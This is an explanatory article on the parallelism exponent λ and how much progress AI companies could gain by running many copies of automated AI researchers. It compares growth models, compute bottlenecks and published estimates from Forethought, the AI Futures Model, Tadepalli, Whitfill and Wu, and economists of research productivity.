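# Parallelization penalties when many AI research copies work on safety or capabilities problems

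## What it means to add copies of an AI researcher

A research group that doubles in size rarely makes progress twice as fast, because people working on a problem at the same time partly repeat and obstruct one another's work. This shortfall is called the parallelization penalty. Economists have studied it in human science for decades. It now matters in practice to AI companies because they are automating their own research, which could let them add researchers by starting more copies of a model.

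A copy is one running instance of an AI model. Many copies can share the same weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves. If a company replaces 1,000 human researchers with 1,000,000 copies, each as skilled and as fast as one of those researchers, it has 1,000 times as much research labour.

A car maker with 1,000 times the workers, machines and land could build 1,000 copies of its factory and make 1,000 times as many cars. Trammell (2026) explains in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that scaling up research doesn't guarantee a proportional gain. Everyone can use the same idea at once, so a second team that finds the same algorithm adds almost nothing. Extra researchers help only to the extent that someone can split the work into different useful pieces and combine the results.

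### Why there would be so many copies

Training a large model takes far more computing power than running it. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies AI trends, estimates that training takes tens of thousands of GPUs (the chips that do most AI computation), while one running instance takes a few dozen. After training, the company can use the same chips to run roughly a thousand instances. Each instance can process many streams of text at once, so the number of copies is much larger. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates that the compute behind a frontier model of that time could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies, each producing about ten words per second. By the same reasoning, the number would reach many millions within a few years.

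In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated how many human workers OpenAI's hardware could match on tasks that its models could already do. It started from an estimate that GPT-5 produced about 19 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day. If a person thinks through some 240,000 tokens in a working day, that output equals 80 million workers. A second method, based on the tokens GPT-5 needed to finish software tasks of known human length, gives 2.4 to 24 million. The combined estimate was 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. A million copies falls within that interval, and even the low end is 40 times the roughly 10,000 people whom frontier AI companies employed between them.

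Actual use is still far below it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, where an agent is a model that carries out tasks on its own. Equal skill is also still an assumption, at least for inventing new methods. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked frontier models to discover a training technique as good as one from a recent human-written paper that the models had never seen. The best attempts reached 15% of that technique's gain.

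### What the copies would work on

Capabilities research aims to make AI systems more capable, or cheaper to train and run. It includes work such as speeding up training code and building scaffolding, the software around a model that can let it use a web browser or link several model calls into an agent. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes a standing test of the first kind of work, in which the company gives its model Claude a program that trains a small AI model and asks for the fastest version that still passes the same correctness checks.

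Alignment research, or safety research, is work meant to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and to check that they do. One open problem is whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. This is a stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. Another is how to build monitors that catch a model misbehaving during training.

Safety and capabilities research overlap in places. Forethought counts reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, among the big capability advances, while alignment researchers count it as an advance in their own field. The distinction still matters because, as OpenAI points out, an automated AI researcher can also be an automated alignment researcher, so a company has to decide how many copies to assign to each field. How much progress those copies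 make depends on the size of the parallelization penalty in each.

### More, faster or better

A company can add research labour by running more copies of an AI researcher, running each copy faster, or building better copies that have sounder judgement about which experiments to run. Running a copy faster raises its serial speed, which is how fast one researcher thinks and works.

*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (Greenblatt and Lifland, 2025) presents a thought experiment that changes the number, speed and quality of researchers at once. An ordinary AI company has 4,000 researchers and engineers and a year to work. Its automated counterpart has the same total compute for experiments but 200,000 AI workers, each as good as the world's 100 best humans and 50 times as fast as the ordinary company's staff. Working around the clock accounts for a factor of three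 in that speed. Number and speed together multiply the labour by 2,500, before any allowance for quality. Greenblatt and Lifland's best guess is that algorithmic progress would be only about 20 times as fast, which suggests that progress can increase far less than labour, partly because compute is fixed.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects to the standard growth model because it implies that enough ordinary copies can always replace a better one. In that model, some number of first-year computer-science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and builds a model that separates the share of research tasks that AI can do at all from the amount of work that a given stock of compute yields on those tasks. Increasing the amount of work is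 like adding copies, but if the share of tasks does not grow, the tasks that AI cannot do eventually limit research progress.

More copies and more time are easier to confuse, because both can add the same number of copy-days. In the earlier example of speeding up a training program, if one attempt (an edit, a run and a timing) takes a day, one copy working for 100 days makes 100 attempts, each starting from the best version so far. If the average attempt cuts the running time by 2%, the program ends up about 7.5 times as fast.

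When 100 copies work on the same program for one day, they all start from the same slow version. Because they are the same model with the same information, many will try the same obvious edit, and the company pays for this duplication. Where the edits differ, the copies have to coordinate. Some copy has to collect and merge the edits, and two that work separately may fail together. Other edits make sense only once an earlier one is in place, so no copy can find them that day. Extra copies don't help with these steps because they have to happen in sequence.

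The comparison reverses when the task is to test 100 settings from an existing list. 100 copies finish in a day what would take one copy 100 days, and they get the same answer. Most research falls between these two cases.

### The exponent λ

Economists usually fold all three causes into one number, the parallelism exponent, written λ (lambda). It is the power to which parallel research effort is raised:

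gain = N^λ

N is the factor by which the number of researchers grows, and the gain is the factor by which progress speeds up, with compute and everything else held constant. There is no penalty when λ = 1, and the extra researchers would add nothing when λ = 0. Tadepalli calls λ the stepping-on-toes parameter, after the economists' name for the effect. Full growth models include this term in a larger equation that also accounts for ideas getting harder to find.

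| Researchers multiplied by | Gain at λ = 1 | Gain at λ = 0.6 | Gain at λ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 10 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 63 | 16 |

The bottom row shows the company with a million copies, a thousandfold increase in staff. Its research goes 63 times as fast as before if λ = 0.6, but only 16 times as fast if λ = 0.4. These values illustrate a milder and a harsher penalty. The difference between them hardly matters when staff doubles, so λ could matter a great deal for an automated laboratory even though it made little difference to a growing human one.

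Serial speed avoids this penalty because making a copy faster adds no new researchers whose work could overlap with its own. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) presented five researchers at leading AI companies with a scenario in which 30 digital copies replace each employee and think 30 times as fast, a 900-fold rise in labour. At λ = 0.6, the 30 copies multiply research output by 7.7, and their speed multiplies it by another 30, for a total of about 230. If the same 900-fold rise came entirely from copies at human speed, the total would be 59. This calculation overstates the benefit of speed because it leaves out any time spent waiting for experiments to finish, and the researchers expected compute for experiments to be a bottleneck. That limit is separate from λ, since a company could run short of chips even if its copies were perfectly coordinated.

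λ may also vary with the number of researchers. The second thousand researchers probably get in each other's way less than the second million. Greenblatt and Lifland roughly allow for this. Their comparison amounts to an exponent of 0.7 between 800 and 4,000 employees and 0.3 between 4,000 and 200,000. On those figures, the first fivefold increase multiplies progress by 3.1, and the fiftyfold increase that follows multiplies it by 3.2.

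### Amdahl's law and the fixed ceiling

Computer engineers have a different formula for a similar problem. Amdahl's law, after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the speedup of a fixed task when N processors share it. If a fraction p of the work can run in parallel and the rest cannot, then

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

Suppose that 95% of a project can be divided perfectly among copies and 5% has to be done in order. Ten copies finish it 6.9 times as fast as one, and 1,000 copies finish it 19.6 times as fast. Adding more copies can't raise the speedup above 20, because the 5% still takes the same amount of time. If only half the work can be divided, the speedup is limited to 2.

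Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, tested Amdahl's law on teams of one to five AI agents. Each team had 20 programming subtasks, which the experimenters assigned in advance to minimize coordination. In one version, 18 of the subtasks were independent; in another, 16 depended on one another. The speedups followed the order the law predicts, with the largest on the highly parallel tasks and almost none on the highly serial ones. Even on the parallel tasks, the gains fell short of the law's prediction overall. This is expected if the formula gives a best case, since it has no term for duplicated work or coordination overhead. The results may not extend to a million agents, since the largest team had only five.

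The serial part of the work can be mundane. At Anthropic, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and human review of that code has become a new bottleneck. In biology, researchers at OpenAI, PerturbAI and Scripps Research set 1,946 agents to work on existing mouse-brain data and had leads in 32 minutes, according to EconoTimes' *AI Agents Analyze Mouse-Brain Data in 32 Minutes, but Leads Need Testing* (2026). The analysis divided very well among the agents, but the leads still need laboratory tests, which more agents reading the same data will not shorten.

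Unlike Amdahl's law, a power law such as N^λ has no ceiling. At λ = 0.4, every tenfold increase in copies multiplies progress by 2.5, whether from 10 to 100 or from 10 million to 100 million. Each such step requires adding ten times as many copies as the last, so the return per copy shrinks but never reaches zero. For the project that is 95% parallel, Amdahl's law gives the larger speedup up to about 1,700 copies. Beyond that the power law does, and at a million copies it gives a speedup of 250, compared with 20 under Amdahl's law. The two formulas could be hard to tell apart using data from small teams, and choosing the wrong one could make an estimate for large teams wrong by a factor of ten.

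Neither Amdahl's law nor the power law quite fits research. Amdahl's law holds the task fixed, but a company with a million copies would take on more and larger projects. The power law allows any speed, given enough researchers. Trammell gives the example of a robot factory whose owner wants to double its productivity. No number of today's engineers could do this in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, build them and test them, probably over several rounds. A good enough simulator of the production line would let them run many of those tests at once. Trammell calls such tools parallelization technology. Researchers can use them to raise the limit on speed, but raising it is itself research and takes time.

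## The parallelism exponent in models of AI progress

N^λ gives the immediate gain when a company adds researchers. Over the following months, the easy improvements run out, and in an automated laboratory better software lets the company run more copies on the same chips. Growth models combine λ with both effects in one equation. Modellers have put λ in different places in that equation, and forecasts depend a good deal on where it goes.

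### Jones's law

In the model of economic growth that Paul Romer published in 1990, a fixed number of researchers makes technology improve by a constant percentage each year, and twice as many researchers make it improve twice as fast for ever. Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of industrialised economies contradicts this prediction and proposed a modified model. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, write its central equation as

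(1/A) · dA/dt = θ · A^(−β) · I^λ

A is the level of technology, I is the research input (such as the number of researchers), and θ is a constant. The left side is the growth rate of technology. β is the difficulty exponent. When β is positive, the growth rate falls as A rises, because ideas get harder to find. Romer's model is the special case where β = 0 and λ = 1.

Both exponents lower the return to research. The effect of λ is immediate, since doubling the researchers today multiplies today's progress by 2^λ, while β takes effect later, as the progress those researchers make lowers the return to further research.

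If research input grows at a steady rate, technology eventually does too. The growth rate can stay constant only if the rise in I^λ exactly offsets the fall in A^(−β), which requires

β × (growth rate of A) = λ × (growth rate of I)

The ratio λ/β is therefore the number of times technology doubles for each doubling of research input. Economists call this ratio r, the returns to research effort.

### The same law for AI software

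Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Houlden, adapts the law to a company whose AI systems have taken over all of its AI research:

dS/dt = a · R^λ · S^(1−β)

R = (bL)^α · (cC)^(1−α)

L = d · S

S is the level of AI software, which covers everything that improves AI except more computing power, including algorithms, data, fine-tuning and scaffolding. L is the labour that goes into improving software, and C is the compute available for experiments, which stays constant. R is the research input that labour and compute produce together. The constants a, b, c and d are set so that the equations match the growth rates at the start of the simulation.

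α is the labour share. At α = 0.5, doubling labour alone multiplies R by 1.4, and doubling labour and compute together doubles it. This way of combining two inputs, known as Cobb-Douglas, implies that enough extra labour can always make up for a shortage of compute, though on worse and worse terms.

The third equation completes the feedback loop by linking better AI to more research. Software counts as having doubled when the company can run twice as many equally good copies on the same chips. Forethought also counts improvements that make each copy faster or more capable, converting them into the number of extra copies that would speed up progress by the same amount.

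To find out whether progress accelerates, put the third equation into the second and the second into the first, then divide by S. Everything except S is constant, so

growth rate of S = constant × S^(λα − β)

Each doubling of software multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λα − β), and the next doubling takes 2^(β − λα) times as long as the one before. Progress accelerates if λα is greater than β, which is the same as

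r = λα/β > 1

Unlike Jones's ratio, this r includes α, because after full automation labour grows while compute stays fixed. With Forethought's median values (λ = 0.6, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25), r is 1.2, so progress accelerates slightly, with each doubling taking 97% as long as the last.

The size of the change also depends on p = λα, the exponent on labour alone. If the company doubled its labour overnight, the pace of progress would be multiplied by 2^p. Since β equals p/r, the next doubling takes 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the last. The table gives this multiplier for Forethought's low, median and high values of p.

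| | p = 0.15 | p = 0.3 | p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.6 | 1.07 | 1.15 | 1.32 |
| r = 1.2 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| r = 2.4 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.78 |

Progress accelerates when r is above 1 and slows when r is below 1. A larger p makes either change happen faster but doesn't affect which one occurs. At the median values, software has to double 20 times, a millionfold improvement, before the pace of progress doubles.

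Taken literally, the equations imply that software becomes infinitely good in a finite time whenever r exceeds 1. Forethought prevents this by setting a limit on how good software can get and lowering r a little with each doubling. Its median guess is that progress stops accelerating and begins to slow after training efficiency has improved by a few orders of magnitude. The equations still don't limit how many copies can work usefully at once, a gap Trammell points out.

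### Why the data reveal r but not λ

Nobody has measured β on its own, so there is no good reason to keep Forethought's β = 0.25 when replacing its λ = 0.6 with a harsher 0.4. If β does stay at 0.25, with α = 0.5, r falls to 0.8 and the intelligence explosion dies out.

Researchers can measure how fast training efficiency and the number of researchers grow. Epoch AI's analysis of computer vision found that training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of the number of researchers. Forethought raises that figure to 4 to include gains in capability and improvements made after the main training run, which the vision data don't cover. It then lowers the figure to 1.2 because, in its scenario, compute has stopped growing and the easiest improvements have already been made. Its final range is wide, from 0.4 to 3.6.

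Under steady growth, the ratio of output growth to input growth depends on λ and β only through λ/β, so λ = 0.6 with β = 0.25 fits such data as well as λ = 0.3 with β = 0.125. Lowering λ to 0.4 while keeping r = 1.2 therefore requires lowering β to about 0.17, and progress still accelerates, but more gradually. Forethought accounts for this by drawing r and p independently in its simulations, so a high draw of p implies a high β.

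λ matters all the same, because an automated laboratory would not grow steadily. Suppose r is 1.2 and a company's labour jumps a thousandfold overnight and then stays there, with compute fixed. If p = 0.15, progress speeds up by a factor of 2.8, and if p = 0.6, by a factor of 63. If software had been doubling once a year before the jump, the next tenfold improvement takes about 16 months in the first case and five weeks in the second.

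The faster company also uses up its easy ideas sooner, because for a given r, a higher p means a higher β. At both companies, growth has returned to its old rate by the time software is about 4,000 times better. So r determines how much progress the extra labour produces before the boost wears off, and p determines how soon that progress comes. No one can distinguish the two companies by their record of smooth growth, but the difference matters a lot to anyone who has to prepare for the result.

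In principle, a sudden change in research effort could separate the exponents, because the immediate response would reveal λ and the later fading would reveal β. But research inputs are hard to measure. Erdil and colleagues give the example of computer chess, where one could count the people who work on the leading engines or everyone in the world who works on game-playing programs, and the first number can grow far faster than the second. They report that often no available measure of research input fits the data significantly better than assuming λ = 0, which would mean that research effort has no effect. A poor measure can also make λ look too small. If research is measured by patents, and a change in the law makes their number jump while technology doesn't respond, extra research will appear to achieve very little.

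### Where the exponent goes

In the law of motion above, λ applies to R, so it penalises all labour and compute together. Forethought puts it somewhere else when estimating the initial jump from automation, for which it uses the same scenario of 30 copies per researcher at 30 times human speed. There λ applies only to the number of copies. With α = 0.5 and λ = 0.6, the two versions give

- λ on the number of copies only: 30^0.3 × 30^0.5 = 2.8 × 5.5, or about 15
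- λ on all labour: 900^0.3, or about 7.7

The figure of 15 is about the square root of the earlier 230-fold gain for this scenario, because compute has half of the weight. It is also the better interpretation of λ, because the parallelization penalty does not apply to serial speed.

The two versions can be reconciled. The 7.7 comes from treating one copy at 30 times the speed as equal to 30 ordinary copies. But if λ is 0.6, matching a 30-fold gain in speed would take about 290 times as many copies, because 290^0.6 is about 30. The scenario is then equivalent to some 8,700 ordinary copies for each human researcher, and 8,700^0.3 is again about 15. The law of motion is consistent with the headcount version as long as L counts parallel copies, as Forethought's definition of S implies, so L should be about 8,700 rather than 900.

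Changing where λ applies also changes the return to compute. Doubling the chips multiplies progress by 2^0.3, or 1.23, when λ applies to R, and by 2^0.5, or 1.41, when it applies only to headcount. Penalising compute makes sense if researchers who duplicate one another's ideas also run duplicate experiments, but it makes less sense when a single team uses extra chips to run a larger experiment.

Forethought's final median for the initial speed-up is 8, which resembles the second version's result but was reached differently. Its other methods gave estimates from 5 to 28 for AI of roughly this level. Forethought chose a cautious figure, partly because weaker AI systems would already have found some of the easy gains.

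Other economists apply λ to a broader total. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) applies it to labour and compute combined, as in Forethought's law of motion. Tadepalli applies it to the combined output of humans and AI copies and leaves compute for experiments out of the model. In that model, if AI could do every research task, the speed-up would be the full 59-fold gain calculated earlier for copies at human speed. The figures of 59 and 7.7 both use a λ of 0.6, so they assume the same penalty for researchers getting in each other's way.

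### The AI Futures Model

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) divides research into writing code, running experiments and deciding which experiments are worth running. It applies λ only to writing code.

The calculation first adds up human and AI coding labour across many tasks that are poor substitutes for one another. It then raises the total to the power λ, which defaults to about 0.5, so quadrupling the coding labour only doubles its effective amount. The same exponent applies to human and AI coders, although the two groups might well duplicate work to different degrees.

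The model then combines the reduced coding labour with compute for experiments to get experiment throughput. These inputs are slight complements, so extra coding labour can't fully make up for missing chips, and throughput has a maximum. The modellers are very unsure how high this maximum is. Their 90% interval for the rate of progress with unlimited coding labour runs from 2 to about 200 times the starting rate.

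Finally, the model multiplies throughput by research taste, the skill of choosing research directions and learning from experiments. The product determines software progress through a law like Jones's, with a difficulty exponent β but no further parallelism exponent λ.

Taste is therefore not subject to the parallelization penalty. Doubling it doubles research effort, while doubling the number of coders multiplies effort by less than 1.4. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, the fastest takeoffs usually involve a "taste-only singularity", an intelligence explosion in which better taste alone makes each doubling of AI capabilities quicker than the last. This happens if taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find, whatever the value of λ. A taste-only singularity occurred in 38% of the simulations. In the median case, each doubling would take 20% longer than the one before if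 only taste were improving.

The table compares the versions for the same 900-fold rise in labour at λ = 0.6. For the AI Futures Model, it holds taste constant and gives coding labour and compute equal weight, an assumption made here for illustration.

| Version | What λ applies to | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli, all tasks automated | All research output, no experiment compute | 59 |
| Forethought, initial jump | Number of copies | 15 |
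| Whitfill and Wu, Cobb-Douglas case | All labour and compute | 7.7 |
| AI Futures Model | Coding labour | 5.6 |

The low figure in the last row is misleading on its own, because the modellers expect most of the later acceleration to come from research taste. They consider taste a much more natural unit for measuring AI progress than the number of parallel workers. If they are right, even a quite low λ might not slow an intelligence explosion much, though it would still delay the earlier stage, when automated coding speeds up research. But they also say that only some of the model's parameter values are based on data and that the others are intuitive guesses.

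The AI Futures Project, the group behind the model, updated it in 2026. The new version explicitly simulates training runs, which makes takeoff somewhat slower because a better algorithm helps only after the company has trained a model with it. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, also raised his estimate of how quickly AI research taste improves, from 2.1 to 2.3 on the model's scale. The remaining changes concern the timing of automated coding, and λ is unchanged.

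METR, which evaluates the capabilities of AI models, published a simpler version of the AI Futures Model in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). This version makes deliberately conservative assumptions, but most of its simulations still end with research output 300 to 3,000 times as high by 2035. The forecast suggests that very large increases in research effort don't depend on the more speculative assumptions about taste.

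### Too few chips is a different problem

If a company multiplies its researchers but keeps the same chips, progress speeds up less than proportionally, even if λ = 1. With α = 0.5, a thousandfold rise in labour speeds up progress by a factor of 32, because the copies don't have enough chips to test all their ideas.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes several shortages of this kind. Human labour can run short if AI can do only some parts of the research. Compute can also run short, whether for experiments, for running the AI researchers or for training new models. Each shortage can reduce how much improvements in AI speed up algorithmic progress.

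The effect of a shortage of experiment compute depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily labour can replace compute. Researchers can sometimes use less compute by designing a better experiment or running it at a smaller scale. If σ is above 1, labour replaces compute fairly well, and if σ is 0, extra labour is useless without extra compute. Whitfill and Wu use a production function that allows any value of σ, then raise its result to the power λ. The table applies their formula to a thousandfold rise in labour, with equal weights on labour and compute.

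| Elasticity of substitution | Speed-up at λ = 1 | Speed-up at λ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| σ = 0 | 1 | 1 |
| σ = 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| σ = 1 | 32 | 7.9 |
| σ = 2.58 | 330 | 32 |

λ makes a large difference in the bottom two rows and hardly any in the top two, where compute has already used up nearly all of the possible gain. The same pattern appears in the conditions for an intelligence explosion with fixed compute. If σ is above 1, progress explodes when λ is greater than β. If σ is exactly 1, labour's share enters as well and the condition becomes λα > β, which is Forethought's. Below 1, no value of λ is high enough. Research effort then has a maximum, and progress could explode only if ideas got easier to find over time, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

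They estimated σ at 2.58 from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over that period. If companies respond by buying much more compute per employee, compute and labor are probably good substitutes.

But the experiments that matter may be those close to the size of the largest models, and these have become more expensive as the models have grown. When Whitfill and Wu counted experiments of that size instead of raw compute, they estimated σ at −0.10. The theory does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

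So the same 27 data points support both the bottom row of the table and the top one. Neither estimate is strong evidence. Figures on research compute were not available for each company, so the calculation assumes that research compute was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. In the second version, this means assuming that the number of frontier experiments never changed.

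Interviews suggest that compute is less of a bottleneck. Forethought cites AI researchers who expected to make progress 40% more slowly with a tenth of the compute, which implies an exponent on compute of about 0.22, well below the 0.5 in Forethought's headcount version. But the researchers were imagining their present jobs with fewer chips, while an automated company would have perhaps a thousand times as much labour per chip.

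### Counting the same loss twice

Because both problems reduce the return to extra researchers, an estimate of one can easily include the other. Suppose someone estimates that a laboratory with ten times the staff and the same chips would go twice as fast. This gives an exponent of 0.3, which is an estimate of p and already includes the effect of the chip shortage. If a forecaster calls it λ and multiplies it by α = 0.5, the exponent falls to 0.15 and the predicted speedup from a thousandfold rise in labour falls from 7.9 times to 2.8 times.

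Historical data can lead to the opposite error because AI companies have added chips along with researchers, so comparing progress with headcount alone overstates the researchers' contribution. In Forethought's equations, if compute and labour had grown at the same rate and α were 0.5, the measured ratio would be twice the r that applies once compute stops growing.

Forethought corrects for this by lowering r from 4 to 3, a reduction of less than half. It argues that the most important experiments grew along with the supply of compute, so the number a company could run did not really rise. The argument is reasonable and close to the reasoning behind Whitfill and Wu's second estimate, but the conclusion depends heavily on the size of the correction. If Forethought had halved r and its later adjustments had stayed proportionally the same, the final r would be about 0.8 instead of 1.2, and software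 progress would slow down after the initial jump.

### When some tasks stay human

All of these calculations are harder to apply if AI can do only part of the research. Tadepalli's task-based model keeps a law like Jones's but treats the tasks as complements, so high output on one task does not make up for a shortage on another.

The tasks that AI can't do limit what extra copies can achieve, even before λ has any effect. At Tadepalli's baseline value for how well tasks substitute for one another, if AI can do half of the tasks, an unlimited number of copies raises research output to at most 5.9 times what humans could produce alone. With λ = 0.6, that makes progress at most 2.9 times as fast. If AI can do 90% of the tasks, the limits rise to about 370 times the output and 35 times the speed. A company that already has plenty of copies would gain far more from automating another task than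 from starting another million copies.

An intelligence explosion in this model needs two things to improve quickly enough:

- Efficiency, the amount of research each chip yields on automated tasks: λη > β
- Capability, the share of tasks that AI can do: λμ > (1 − σ)β

η is the percentage by which efficiency rises when the level of AI technology rises by 1%, and μ is the percentage by which the human-only share of tasks shrinks. σ now measures substitution between tasks. Capability gains alone are not enough, because the company then spreads the same AI labour over more tasks. λ multiplies the left side of both conditions, so a larger parallelization penalty makes each of them harder to meet.

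Tadepalli doesn't need a separate value for λ, however, because dividing through by β turns each condition into a ratio of growth rates, as in Jones's law. AI efficiency has recently grown about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold. Measured in doublings, the ratio is 1.07, just above the threshold of 1. The equivalent ratio for capability is 3.45. Both conditions held in 49% of simulations, and the efficiency condition was the weaker of the two in 80%. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an intelligence explosion because the inputs are very uncertain.

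This model omits the compute bottleneck, and a ratio of 1.07 leaves almost no room for one. If experiment compute had half the weight in research and had been growing as fast as the research staff, the efficiency figure with compute held fixed would be about 0.5. Progress would then slow no matter how many of the remaining human tasks AI learned to do.

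## How large the penalty is estimated to be

Most forecasts of automated AI research use a λ between 0.5 and 0.7. Economists have estimated the same exponent for human research since the 1980s, and their results range from about 0.1 to more than 1. If a company multiplies its number of researchers by 1,000, a λ of 0.1 doubles the rate of progress, while a λ of 1 multiplies it by 1,000.

### The values in forecasts

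Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy simulates how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them, with a median of about three years. The model's default λ is 0.7. *Review report of Davidson on takeoff speeds 2023* argues for a much harsher penalty and finds that lowering λ to 0.1 delays full automation by five years, from 2040 to 2045. This delay is short for such a large change in λ, but λ does not affect how much companies spend on larger training runs, which also drives progress in the model.

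The exponent in this model also reduces the gain from faster serial work. One reader of the review gave the example of AI that takes over coding and lets the same researchers work twice as fast. The model counts this doubling as a gain of 2^0.7, or about 1.6 times.

Ryan Greenblatt, who co-wrote the slow-corporations thought experiment, has a median estimate of about 0.55 for adding researchers to an already large staff and considers 0.4 harsh but plausible.

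| Forecast | λ | What λ applies to | Basis | 1,000^λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's takeoff model (2023) | 0.7 | All hardware and software research | Modeller's default | 126 |
| Davidson and Houlden (2025) | 0.6 | Labour and compute together, or copies alone for the initial jump | Judgement | 63 |
| Greenblatt, median | 0.55 | Number of researchers | Judgement | 45 |
| AI Futures Model | about 0.5 | Coding labour | Modellers' default | 32 |
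| Greenblatt, harsh case | 0.4 | Number of researchers | Recollection of software studies | 16 |

None of these values is a statistical estimate from AI research. Forecasters also borrow values from one another, so the agreement between their forecasts is weaker evidence than it looks. Greenblatt, for example, has used Davidson's 0.7 to convert a yearly doubling of AI companies' quality-adjusted staff into a 1.6-fold rise in speed.

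Some exponents resemble λ but also reflect the shortage of chips. Thomas Kwa, who built METR's simpler timelines model, puts the exponent on labour at roughly 0.1 to 0.3. Compute is a separate input in that model, so this figure corresponds to p, the exponent on labour alone. If labour and compute have equal weight, a p in that range implies a λ of 0.2 to 0.6, which overlaps with the other forecasts.

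The same ambiguity may affect the value of 0.4. Another forecaster told Greenblatt that 0.4 was now their median and that there was not much evidence to estimate it precisely. Greenblatt suspected that this figure already accounted for compute bottlenecks. If it did, the corresponding λ would be 0.8 with equal weights, a milder penalty than any in the table.

### What economists have measured

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017), the best-known study of declining research productivity, sets λ to 1 rather than estimating it. From 1971 to 2014, the number of transistors on a computer chip kept doubling about every two years, while research effort rose 18-fold. This implies that research productivity fell by a factor of 18 if λ = 1, 8.7 if λ = 0.75, and 4.2 if λ = 0.5.

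Productivity falls at any λ above zero, so Bloom and colleagues can reach their conclusion without knowing the true value. A forecaster needs that value to estimate how much faster 18 times as many researchers would make progress.

Bloom and colleagues had other reasons for the choice. They measure research effort as R&D spending divided by the wage of skilled workers, so less talented recruits, who earn less, already count for less. They also expect duplication to be worse when research doubles within a year than when it grows gradually, so λ may differ between the short run and the long run. They add that economists have reached no consensus on λ. Michael Kremer, for example, considered a value above 1 because researchers might make one another more productive.

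In an appendix, Bloom and colleagues repeat their main results with λ = 0.75 as a check. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses this value as a conservative estimate for AI, so that 100 times as much research effort gives about 30 times as much progress over a year. It cites Bloom and colleagues for the value, although they only tested it as an alternative to 1. It also cites the economists Charles Jones and John Williams for some evidence that λ is above 0.5.

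Studies that estimate the exponent directly have mostly found lower values. Many use patents, and measure the percentage increase in patents from 1% more R&D. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists several such estimates for the United States. Samuel Kortum's estimates in two studies run from 0.12 to 0.3, and Hall and colleagues' from 0.16 to 0.34. At 0.3, doubling R&D yields 23% more patents. An older estimate, by Pakes and Griliches, is 0.56. It adds up the effects of R&D over several years, which may partly explain why it is higher.

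Patent counts are a poor measure of progress because they give a minor improvement the same weight as a breakthrough. If a company spends extra money on fewer but larger inventions, it will seem to gain very little, which could make λ look too low. Comparisons between companies can also miss duplication. If two rivals make the same discovery at the same time, the relation between either company's own spending and its patents may not reflect the cost of the overlap, which could make λ look too high.

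*Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (Sequeira and Neves, 2020) is a meta-analysis of the published estimates. It found an average exponent of about 0.2, which is a severe penalty. But the estimates varied widely, and there was some evidence of publication bias, the tendency of journals to favour certain results. The exponent was higher in studies that measured research by labour and in those that used instrumental variables. Instrumental variables can correct for errors in measuring research, which tend to pull estimates towards zero. So the true value is probably above 0.2, though the meta-analysis can't show by how much.

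Data on the whole economy do not give a precise estimate of λ. Erdil and colleagues fitted Jones's law to US productivity from 1948 to 2014, using the researcher numbers from Bloom and colleagues. Their best estimate of λ was 1.33, with a standard error of about 0.8. Zero and every value in the forecasts lie within two standard errors of this estimate. The estimate is imprecise because productivity and the number of researchers rose almost in step, with a correlation of 0.974. By Erdil and colleagues' rule of thumb, 67 years of such data contain about as much information on λ as three years would if the two series were uncorrelated.

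### The origin of 0.4

Software should be a better guide to AI research than the economy as a whole. Greenblatt used 0.4 as roughly the harshest existing estimate of the penalty and believed it came from studies of software engineering. But Greenblatt gave no author, title or date, so the studies can't be traced from that remark.

The closest published figure is a λ of 0.39, which Erdil and colleagues estimated for the open-source chess engine Stockfish using 255 measurements of its software efficiency between 2013 and 2024. The standard error is 0.08, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.24 to 0.55. Taken at face value, this estimate would support the forecasts of a harsher penalty and count against λ values of 0.6 and 0.7. It is similar to the number from the studies that Greenblatt had in mind, but nothing else links it to them.

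The Stockfish estimate also uses a different research input, the number of tests per day on the project's shared testing platform rather than the number of developers. One developer can submit many small variants of the same idea, which add little even if a second developer would have added a lot. Because a test needs both a person's idea and computing power, this λ resembles the exponent on labour and compute together more than the exponent on headcount. Developers may also run more tests when a line of work looks promising, which could bias the estimate in either direction.

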